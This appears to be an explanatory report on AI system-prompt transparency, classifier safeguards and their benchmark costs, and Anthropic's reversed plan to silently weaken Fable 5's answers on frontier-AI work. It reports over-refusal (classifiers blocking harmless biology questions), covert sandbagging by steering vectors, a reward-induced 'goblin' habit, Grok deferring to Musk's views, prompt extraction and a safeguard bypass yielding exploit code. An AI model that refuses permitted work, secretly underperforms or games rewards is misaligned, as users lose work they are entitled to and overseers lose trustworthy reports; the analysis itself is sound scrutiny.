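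Sometimes the system card gives the reason for a prompt change, as it did for the claude.ai change that largely made up for Fable 5's poorer handling of self-harm. Someone who read only the prompt would see careful instructions on self-harm but not know that they compensated for a weakness in the model. Anthropic confirms that such updates don't apply to its API, so a company building a product such as a counselling app would learn only from the card that it needed its own fix.

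Readers have to guess the reasons for other changes. The Fable 5.1 prompt has a new paragraph on illegal drugs. Under it, Claude can describe dangerous interactions and signs of overdose and refer users to harm-reduction sites such as DanceSafe, but should decline to give doses, timings or combinations. Willison checked every earlier prompt on record and found no links to websites other than Anthropic's own. The paragraph seems meant to correct answers that had gone too far, though a complaint or a change of policy could also have led to it.

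The largest addition forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, even in part. Willison had a stronger guess about the reason for this rule, which appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of lyrics. He doubted that the timing was a coincidence. The rule has an exception for songs and poems from before 1929, but Claude should decline if it is unsure of the date. It should also decline when a user pastes in lines one at a time and describes them as their own song, so it will presumably refuse some real songwriters.

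Anthropic also told Claude not to draw known characters. In its example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude recognises Sonic, declines, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, Fable 5.1 gave almost exactly the same reply, including the axolotl. This was only one trial using Anthropic's own wording, but it shows how closely a model can follow its prompt.

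### The goblin rule

In late April 2026, people reading the Codex prompt noticed that OpenAI had told GPT-5.5 never to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. The rule appeared twice. Gizmodo thought the words were unlikely to be a hidden marker for detecting attacks. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, but an OpenAI employee who works on Codex denied this and partly confirmed that the rule was there because the model kept bringing up goblins.

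OpenAI published a full account a day later in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). It had first noticed the habit after launching GPT-5.1 the previous November, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but it was not alarmed. The mentions became much more common with GPT-5.4, and staff found them concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

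The system prompt for the Nerdy personality included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of this. The rest came from training, where OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style. When staff compared answers to the same problem, the reward tended to be higher for those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped the habit spread. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins. The model then produced more answers like these, and some became examples for later training, which strengthened the habit.

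OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company relied on a line in the prompt for Codex. For users who like the goblins, it also published a command that starts Codex without that line.

In this case, OpenAI needed a prompt to counteract its own training, which had accidentally taught the model a habit. Readers of the prompt could infer the habit from the rule, but only OpenAI had the training records that explained it.

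### Where the published text was incomplete

Anthropic leaves the descriptions of Claude's tools out of the system prompts it publishes. Willison thinks these descriptions may be more useful than the rest of the prompt to people who want to get the most out of the app. In April he asked Claude to list its tools, and it listed 23, for tasks from searching the web to displaying recipes.

Leaving out parts of a prompt can also mislead people who compare versions. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 omits this rule, and an AI-written summary on Willison's site reported that new advice on staying self-respecting had replaced it. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described detailed rules for ending conversations and attributed them to a block of text that follows the core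 prompt. Models sometimes invent such details, but this answer fits Anthropic's later statement that it uses other versions of the prompt, so Anthropic had probably moved the rule out of the published part rather than dropped it.

xAI's omission had more serious consequences. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, a running collection of notes, first blamed a line in the published prompt that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. xAI then blamed different instructions, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. That text appeared nowhere in the repository's history. A careful reader of the published prompts had therefore picked out the wrong line.

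Even the right line of the prompt may explain only part of what happened. Willison also relayed an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models into racism. If Bicking is right, xAI's training had made Grok unusually easy to push that way, which a complete repository would not have shown.

The repository was more useful a few days later. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts on the subject and aligned its answer with his views. xAI acknowledged the problem and published the fix, an instruction to base answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Anyone could read the new instruction and test whether it worked. Willison urged xAI to make the repository update automatically whenever a prompt changes, which would prevent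 a repeat of the earlier gap.

OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared to have a system prompt that its customers did not know about. In August 2025, Willison asked the model for the current date through OpenAI's API, without setting a system prompt, and got the right answer. A model can't know the current date from its training, so something else must have supplied it. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, which showed that his prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

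Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what seemed to be the hidden text, including a setting of 3 out of 10 for answer length. The evidence for this is weaker because Willison could not confirm it directly, but when he asked GPT-5 about its setting without suggesting a number, it replied that it was about 3. A developer who found GPT-5 too terse might have blamed the model or their own instructions, when the likely cause was a default that OpenAI had not documented.

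### The case for secrecy and the case for openness

Neumann and colleagues accept that developers can have legitimate reasons to keep prompts private. Secrecy may make it harder for attackers to manipulate a model or for users to bypass safety rules, and it protects methods that rivals could copy.

Anthropic's lyrics rule probably best illustrates the risk of misuse. It lists particular tricks, such as pasting in a song line by line, so someone determined to get lyrics can look for one that isn't listed. But security researchers who spoke to ITPro in 2024 thought the danger was small. Vincenzo Ciancaglini of Trend Micro said that knowing the prompt might help with some attacks, but that many others don't depend on it and often begin by getting the model to forget it. Shaked Reiner of CyberArk Labs expected attackers to obtain the prompts anyway, so that publishing them would mainly benefit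 ordinary users.

Reiner was largely right. People have coaxed models into reciting their prompts and collected the results in a GitHub repository that more than 55,000 users have starred, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*. The repository's text for Fable 5 is much longer than the one Anthropic publishes. Breunig's *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) works from a copy in the same collection. Leaked texts may contain errors, which matters more to researchers than to attackers, who only have to try them. For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic also uses classifiers, which work whether or not a user has read the prompt.

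Companies have more reason to worry about copying when the prompt is most of the product. In July 2025, OpenAI released study mode, a feature that makes ChatGPT act as a tutor. OpenAI built it from instructions written with teachers and other education specialists. A rival could reuse those instructions, but secrecy gave OpenAI little protection because Willison got what he believed was the full text by asking for it, and several approaches gave the same result. Mistral AI released its Vibe coding agent as open source, with its prompts in separate, readable files.

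Publication can also expose commercial decisions that a company would prefer not to discuss. Anthropic's lyrics rule prompted speculation about its legal troubles within a day of the release of Fable 5.1. This is a real drawback for the company, but a poor reason to withhold instructions from users, because the ones that are awkward to publish are often the ones users most need to know about. Openness has commercial benefits too. Alastair Paterson, who runs a data protection company, told ITPro that Anthropic was trying to look more open than OpenAI and Google.

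The strongest argument for publishing system prompts is that it lets users tell a rule from a fault. A parent whose request for a Sonic banner fails might think Claude is unable to draw Sonic, or try again with different wording. The published prompt shows that Anthropic forbids the picture, so rewording won't help, but another tool might. Neumann and colleagues argue more generally that users may attribute a behaviour to the model itself when a developer asked for it. Most of the 109 people they surveyed wanted to know more about these instructions.

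This benefit depends on the text being reasonably complete. If the published prompt contains no rule that explains a refusal, the cause could be training, a classifier or an unpublished block of text, and the user has to guess which. An incomplete archive that looks complete may be worse than none, as Willison's first diagnosis of Grok suggests. Anthropic's new sentence about unpublished versions is an easy remedy. The company could also list the kinds of text it leaves out, much as California requires developers to describe what they redact from a transparency report.

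### What the US government asks its suppliers to disclose

Governments can demand system prompts that the public never sees. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories give theirs to the AI Office. The United States uses purchasing rules, which began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. To meet the requirement to be open about such judgments, a vendor may disclose the system prompt, the specification, test results or other documents.

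The detailed instructions came from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guides for users
- a way to report outputs that break the rules

The minimum for federal sales thus includes system cards but not system prompts. An agency may ask for prompts if it decides it needs more information, particularly about how the model should respond when the facts are incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. It may also ask what kinds of output the vendor's filters restrict. Vought's memo does not require agencies to publish any of this, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

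Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticised the memo for leaving vendors too much choice over what to disclose and letting them evaluate themselves. It also accused the administration of exempting existing contracts. That accusation is somewhat harsh, since Vought asked agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and before extending them. But "where practicable" gives agencies a lot of discretion.

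The Department of Energy went further in May 2026 with a contract clause in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). On request, a contractor must provide enough information to describe the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect a model's behaviour. It must also give advance notice of material changes to safety policies or content moderation that are likely to affect the answers the government gets. The department can withhold payment if the contractor breaks the clause and doesn't correct the breach. However, the clause requires a description rather than the full text, and a summary of Grok's prompt in July 2025 could easily have left out the sentence that xAI later blamed.

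In March this year, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a clause barring AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. This would have put many ordinary safeguards in doubt. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), GSA dropped that provision in June but tightened the neutrality rule. Contractors would have had to ensure that nobody introduced ideological bias through training data, system prompts or other settings.

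Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version drops most of that language. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may stop using the model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October, but formal rulemaking is still to come, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

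Unlike reading prompts, testing can detect a slanted answer whether the slant comes from the prompt or from training. An agency could not have learned from any prompt that ChatGPT would mention goblins in ordinary conversations. But a test covers only the prompt in use that day, and a supplier can rewrite the prompt overnight. Under GSA's clause, the contractor then has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias or weakens the model's safeguards.

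## What the restrictions cost users: tests with and without them

Safeguards against misuse also hinder people who mean no harm. The clearest way to measure this is to test the same model with and without its safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 come close to allowing that comparison, because they have the same weights and Anthropic ran both on several benchmarks.

Outsiders could not repeat the comparison because they had no access to Mythos 5. Instead, they compared Fable 5 with its original fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, or compared Fable 5's results before and after Anthropic changed a classifier.

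### From classifier to fallback

Anthropic screens for cybersecurity misuse in two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which is a separate language model. The classifier decides whether to block the conversation, based partly on the probe's result.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. This "safety margin" makes dangerous requests less likely to slip past, and it means that someone who gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

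After a fallback in the Claude apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Switching back may trigger the classifier again, because the original request is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation and they can reword the message.

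Fallback is off by default in the programming interface (API). If a business builds on Fable without setting up fallback, its customers get no answer in cases where Claude app users would get a somewhat weaker one.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block. Anthropic charges for requests that the biology classifier blocks before Fable has written anything. It says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity blocks at that stage. If Opus then answers, Anthropic bills that answer separately.

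Users can at least see these blocks. According to Fortune (2026), Fable 5 launched with another restriction that weakened some answers without any notice to users, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

### The same model with and without safeguards

On most of the benchmarks that Anthropic ran on both versions, the safeguards made almost no difference.

| Benchmark | Task | Mythos 5, no safeguards | Fable 5, safeguards on | Opus 4.8 |
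|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder fixes across several files | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Toolathlon | Office, shopping and data tasks with many tools | 61.7% | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Working from a command line | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

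SWE-bench Pro is the most reassuring of these results for programmers. Opus 4.8 scores 11 points below Mythos 5 on it, so frequent fallback would have lowered Fable's score noticeably. The drop was 0.3 points, about what fallback on 3% of the tasks would produce, and it could also be chance.

Terminal-Bench shows a larger loss. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, a classifier intervened and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Opus scores 5.3 points below Mythos on the benchmark as a whole. If the gap were the same on the trials Opus took over, Fable would lose 0.209 × 5.3, or about 1.1 points, and score 86.9%. It scored 84.3%, 2.6 points below that.

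If Fable did as well as Mythos in the trials without a fallback to Opus, the whole 3.7-point loss came from the 20.9% with one. In those trials, Fable with Opus would have scored nearly 18 points below Mythos (3.7 ÷ 0.209), more than three times the average gap between Mythos and Opus.

One possible reason is that a cyber classifier presumably flags tasks that resemble security work, where Mythos has its largest lead over Opus. Another is that switching models partway through hurts performance, since Opus has to continue from a plan and half-finished work that it didn't produce.

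Chance could also explain much of the gap. Anthropic ran each of 89 tasks five times, for 445 trials per model. If every trial were an independent pass or fail, the standard error, which measures how much a score varies by chance, would be √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 445), or 1.5 points, for Mythos. It would be 1.7 points for Fable and 2.3 points for the difference between them. Two equally good systems would then differ by 3.7 points or more about one time in nine. The unexplained 2.6 points are even weaker evidence of a real effect.

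This estimate is rough. The true chance variation is probably somewhat smaller because both models attempted the same tasks, but differences in equipment also add variation. The benchmark's maintainers tested GPT-5.5 with the same software and effort setting as Anthropic and got 81%, while Anthropic got 83%.

Later results from the testing company Vals AI suggest that flagged tasks succeed less often. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the newer model scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench with fallback on. Fallback occurred in 23 of the 267 tasks, and counting all 23 as failures reduced the score to 79.03%. These figures imply that the model succeeded on 16 of the 23, or 70%, compared with 86% of the rest. Without a run of the unrestricted model on the same tasks, it is unclear whether those tasks were harder or the switch lowered the success rate.

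ProgramBench is missing from the comparison. In this benchmark, a model gets a finished program without its source code and must write code that behaves the same way. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%, depending on how many rounds of work it got, and Opus 4.8 between 79% and 88%. Anthropic reported no score for Fable because its cyber classifiers block the core task. An average of only the published pairs would therefore understate how much the safeguards lower scores, because it would leave out the test they affect most.

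### Low refusal rates and blocked biology questions

Anthropic's models seem to refuse few harmless requests. The company tested them on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the prompts without a system prompt and 0.49%, about one in 200, with the system prompt used on claude.ai. Opus 4.8 also refused 0.49% with that prompt.

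The claude.ai prompt also raised the share of harmful requests that Fable handled safely from 96.94% to 98.51%, which cut unsafe responses by about half. Whether that justifies the extra refusals depends partly on how rare harmful requests are. If a product received 100 sensitive but harmless requests for every harmful one, at these rates the prompt would cause about 30 extra refusals for each unsafe response it prevented. Many people would accept that when the unsafe response could help someone plan violence, but perhaps not when it would do little damage.

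The refusal rates are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which acknowledges that the company launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked". The most likely explanation is that when a classifier flagged a prompt and Opus 4.8 answered it instead, the test didn't count the prompt as refused. Anthropic ran the test with the classifiers and model switching on, and measured how often the model "declined to engage", but it doesn't say how it scored prompts that Opus 4.8 answered. The test set may also have contained few ordinary biology questions.

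A small independent test in June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used such questions. It took the first 15 from each of eight subjects in *MMLU*, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions that covers dozens of subjects. Fable's classifiers blocked all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

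The classifier blocked all 15 elementary biology questions, which is strong evidence that such questions usually triggered it. The results don't firmly show that it was stricter on school biology than on virology, since a difference of four questions in 15 could easily be chance. The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. The tester used Claude Code from the command line, where each block ended in an error, without an answer from Opus. Such an error could halt a larger automated job.

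Anthropic's other launch figure, that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, is consistent with all this. Suppose 4% of sessions concern biology, and a classifier interrupts all of those and 0.5% of the others. The overall rate would be about 4.5%, yet a biologist would be unable to use the model for biology. Anthropic based its figure on early data and presented it as an average. It was accurate on those terms, but people in the affected fields could not use it to predict how often they would be interrupted.

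Complaints came from outside biology too. According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, one customer reported a block in a session where the only input was "hello" and no files were loaded. Another couldn't get help editing a résumé for a job in application security. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that Fable flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Such reports show that the classifiers made some absurd mistakes, but not how common those mistakes were, because people rarely file a report when a request goes through.

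### What outside testers measured

When Fable's classifiers block a question, Opus 4.8 can answer it instead, so independent testers had to decide whether to count those answers towards Fable's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports Vals AI's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.18% when Opus's answers counted and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, because Opus correctly answered about 38% of all the questions after Fable's classifiers had blocked them.

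A chemist using the Claude app would probably care about the higher score, since a correct answer is as good from Opus as from Fable. A company using the API without fallback would get results closer to the lower score. Fallback made little difference on Vals AI's overall index of economically useful tasks, where Fable scored 75.14% with it and 74.92% without it.

Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, recorded fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. This is consistent with Anthropic's lower figure of under 5%, because academic tests contain far more science than most people's conversations do.

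On Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on long tasks, the classifiers stopped Fable in about 35% of tasks, often partway through. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5's 24.0%. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, since diverting 35% of tasks would give a combined rate of 21.0%, but Fable is second with either number.

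Anthropic also requires all users of Fable to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, partly so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, didn't run its verified evaluation because it refused to submit its private questions under that policy. A law firm or hospital with confidential records might object for similar reasons, even if a classifier would never flag its work.

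These tests measured Anthropic's safeguards only. They don't show whether OpenAI's or Google's block harmless requests more or less often.

### A stricter classifier and its effect on debugging

The relaunch of Fable 5 on 1 July made a before-and-after test possible. The US government had imposed the export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time, but warned that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

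Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that, with the restrictions, Fable's score on the company's software engineering benchmark fell by about ten points to 54.8%, still well above Opus 4.8's 45.3%. Almost all of the loss came from tasks in diagnosing faults from the records of a running system, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On tasks in connecting pieces of software, it fell by only two points. On professional-services tasks for agents, the score barely moved, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

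Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier. The pattern fits that explanation because finding faults looks much like searching for a weakness to attack, and Anthropic had predicted trouble in debugging. But Mercor doesn't report how many tasks fell back, so other changes to the service in those three weeks may have contributed.

People who debug software lost a lot for a small gain in security. Anthropic says that the Amazon technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. A larger safety margin may still help against future attacks. Anthropic also worked closely with the government to develop the classifier while Fable was offline, which may have helped users get the model back sooner.

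### What changed with later releases

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier after rewriting the rules that separate restricted from permitted subjects. In Anthropic's own tests, fallbacks on biology fell by about 85%. Users probably noticed this most when asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback.

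Anthropic defends the broad launch classifier by arguing that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. It also argues that a user's purpose often can't be told from the subject of a request. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating a toxic part of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect against. Both points are reasonable, but neither justifies blocking a question about giraffes. The August update shows that Anthropic could make the classifier much more precise within two months.

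Fallback also became less of a drawback because the replacement model improved. By August, biology requests went to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 in September, it listed Opus 5 at 63 on its index, one point above Fable 5 and three below Fable 5.1. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on a coding benchmark from the software company Cursor, Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task, while Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. Users whom the classifiers often interrupted could therefore choose Opus 5 from the start and lose little. Anthropic also runs classifiers on Opus 5, so switching doesn't remove every block.

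Anthropic reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Artificial Analysis found that fallback models produced about 4% of the output in its index. This isn't directly comparable to the 8% for Fable 5, which was a share of tasks. A task that falls back near the end adds little to the fallback models' share of output.

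Restrictions remained after Fable 5.2 launched in November. On its help page for all three Fable models, Anthropic still tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity and doesn't recommend the models for professional biology or drug development. Cybersecurity requests still go to the older Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also uses "false positive" more narrowly than an affected researcher might. In the Fable 5.1 card, it defines the term as blocking a use that the classifier isn't intended to block. If the classifier blocked a chemist designing a harmless drug, Anthropic wouldn't count that as a false positive, because it intends to restrict drug design. This helps explain how Anthropic could state in September that its false positive rates were lowest in biology, distillation and frontier AI development while biologists were still being blocked.

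### Who loses little and who loses a lot

Office workers lose very little to the restrictions. Artificial Analysis recorded fallback in only 2% of the tasks in GDPval-AA, its benchmark of professional work. Lawyers also lose little with Fable 5.1. Its legal research score fell only from 55.29% to 54.33%, even when Vals AI counted every fallback as a failure.

Programmers who write features or fix ordinary bugs can expect results close to the SWE-bench scores, but those who investigate faults in running systems may lose much of Fable's advantage. On SRE Bench, another Vals AI benchmark, Fable 5.1 fell back to Opus in 195 of 262 tasks. It scored 22.90% with Opus's help and 10.69% without it.

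Professional biologists lose more because, at launch, Opus 4.8 answered most of their requests, so they lost roughly the difference in performance between it and Mythos 5. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 scored eight points higher than Opus 4.8 on questions about the structure and function of biological molecules, seven points higher on finding errors in laboratory protocols, and only one point higher on analysing gene activity in single cells. These scores may understate the loss in open-ended research. When Anthropic's scientists compared molecular biology hypotheses without knowing which model had written them, they preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time.

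The bioinformatics company LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused many harmless biology tasks. On most of LatchBio's benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the analysis had begun. In a typical case, the model had already run four commands. LatchBio recommends setting up a fallback model to avoid losing the work. It also found that Fable 5.1 avoids reasoning errors that Opus 5 makes, so a biologist who falls back to Opus 5 may get a worse analysis with no obvious sign of it in the answer.

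Security professionals face the largest gap, and Anthropic intends it. Given known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Defenders use such exploits to learn which flaws are urgent. A classifier can't reliably tell defenders from attackers who make the same request, so Anthropic relies on checking who the user is. It gives vetted organisations access to Mythos, and others with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply for looser safeguards on Opus. A freelance researcher with only the looser Opus safeguards still works with a much weaker model.

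## The June 2026 dispute over a restriction hidden from users

Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with a restriction, hidden from users, on requests for help with building frontier language models. Anthropic described the restriction on page 13 of the system card.

Anthropic has since rewritten that page, but critics had copied the original. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a forum post from the next day, reproduces the passage in full. Anthropic gave three examples of the work it meant: building pipelines for pretraining (the first main stage of training), building systems that spread training over many chips, and designing AI chips. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards, unlike those for biology and cybersecurity, "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but less well than it could. To do this, Anthropic might alter the prompt, adjust the model's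 internal activity with steering vectors, or retrain a small part of the model.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all requests, it would have applied to about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send many more requests than most customers do, which would lower that share, but even at ten times the normal volume it would be 3%, a hundred times the rate for all traffic.

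The launch announcement did not mention any of this. Anthropic listed three areas that its new classifiers covered (cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation) and promised to tell users whenever a weaker model took over. The promise was true of those areas, but someone who read only the announcement would have concluded that Fable never held back without notice. The forum post calls the omission "quite misleading".

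### A day of protest and a reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers, developers and policy experts were protesting on social media within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote of "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, also objected. Some of the critics were safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

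Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday evening, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible to users, and warned that they might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

| | At launch, 9 June | After the reversal |
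|---|---|---|
| Who answers a flagged request | Fable 5, deliberately weakened | Claude Opus 4.8 in the apps; through the API, nobody unless the customer has set up fallback |
| What the user learns | Nothing | That the safeguard has acted, every time |
| Anthropic's account of its reach | About 0.03% of traffic | No figure in the revised passage; more false positives expected |

On 11 June, Anthropic revised the card to match. The new passage describes classifiers that "narrowly target" the building of frontier models and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Anthropic also deleted a reason it had originally given for the restriction, that recent models could accelerate their own development. It did not list this deletion in the change log.

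### Disclosing a rule and telling people when it applies

Anthropic had disclosed the policy, including the work the restriction covered, its methods and an estimate of how often it would apply. But it chose not to tell users when the restriction affected them. Similarly, a phone company can disclose in its contract that it may slow down heavy users, but a customer with a slow connection still won't know whether the company is responsible.

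People were able to argue about this policy because it was disclosed. If users are also notified when the policy affects a request, they can switch to another model, reword the request or report a mistake. A more detailed system card can't replace that notice, because users can't learn from it what happened to a particular request.

In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Jonathon Ready (2026), a developer with a small travel app, wrote that when Claude gives bad advice about a machine-learning component, customers can't tell why. The model may be confused, the problem may be unsolvable, or a hidden restriction may have applied.

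The share of a user's poor answers that the hidden restriction would explain depends on how often that user triggers it. Suppose Fable gives poor answers to 5% of hard questions without any interference, and to every question that triggers the restriction. The restriction would then explain about one poor answer in 170 for a user who triggers it at the average rate of 0.03%, and about nine in ten for a user who triggers it with 30% of requests. Most people's suspicions would therefore have been wrong, but users had no way to find out which group they were in. Ready's app, for example, uses a search-ranking model that Ready trained. Training such a model is very different from building a frontier model, but Anthropic had given examples and no clear boundary.

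Mowshowitz, who supported restricting this work, considered the suspicion more damaging than the restriction. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he argues that having people worry about 3% of their requests is much worse than visibly downgrading 0.3%. His percentages are illustrative, but the argument doesn't depend on exact figures. Anthropic had counted the requests it would weaken but not the much larger number of answers that people would stop trusting.

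On the day of the release, Lambert asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic had no classifier that openly downgraded AI research requests. Anthropic introduced one two days later. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert was still sad to lose access to the latest models for his work, but wrote that the silent manipulation had damaged his trust more than a restriction would have. He could now test Fable in his own work and know whether he was restricted. Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

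Mowshowitz also points out that every AI company inhibits some of its models' answers in ways that users can't see, mostly through training. Developers don't always know what their training has inhibited. The hidden restriction was different because Anthropic would detect a particular kind of request and deliberately weaken the answer, while the answer appeared to be the model's best.

Safety researchers would call this sandbagging if a model did it unprompted, and Anthropic assesses the risk that Claude could undermine research at other AI developers. An outside researcher who caught Fable doing poor work on a training system could not have told whether the model was misaligned or the safeguard was working as designed. Anthropic would have known, but the researcher would have had to rely on Anthropic's account.

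Anthropic had noticed another side effect before the release. It reports in the card's welfare chapter that early prototypes of the safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and that the model showed apparent distress. With the launched version, the model showed no more apparent distress than the unrestricted model did. Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic considered the main ones resolved by the launch. The model prefers the visible version but still has some concerns about it.

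Such statements are weak evidence. The forum post ends with similar remarks from Fable, which called a refusal "honest" and silent weakening much more uncomfortable, but only after a web search that had probably turned up the critics' arguments. The reasoning failures are more informative because they suggest that Anthropic found it hard to make a model worse at one kind of work without disrupting it in other ways.

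### Errors, safety research and competition

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also raises the concern that mistakes would go unreported. Users can't complain about a block they don't know about, whereas complaints about visible classifiers blocking harmless requests have helped Anthropic make those classifiers more precise. Anthropic could also widen a hidden restriction over time, and users would notice at most that the model seemed a little worse.

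Events that week illustrated the value of visible errors. On Wednesday, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus. The next day, Fable answered the same question normally. Whether complaints led to the fix is unknown, but users could see the mistake.

Once the AI research restriction was visible, people also found errors in it, with flags on tasks that do not sound like building a frontier model. A commenter on the forum post was checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint when Opus took over. The work was still good enough that the commenter would have missed the switch without the notice. One of Lambert's readers reported a flag on a question about a little-known research paper from 2012.

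These reports are about the new classifier, which Anthropic had said would make more mistakes. The hidden version may well have made fewer mistakes, but outsiders could not have checked because they could not see which requests it flagged.

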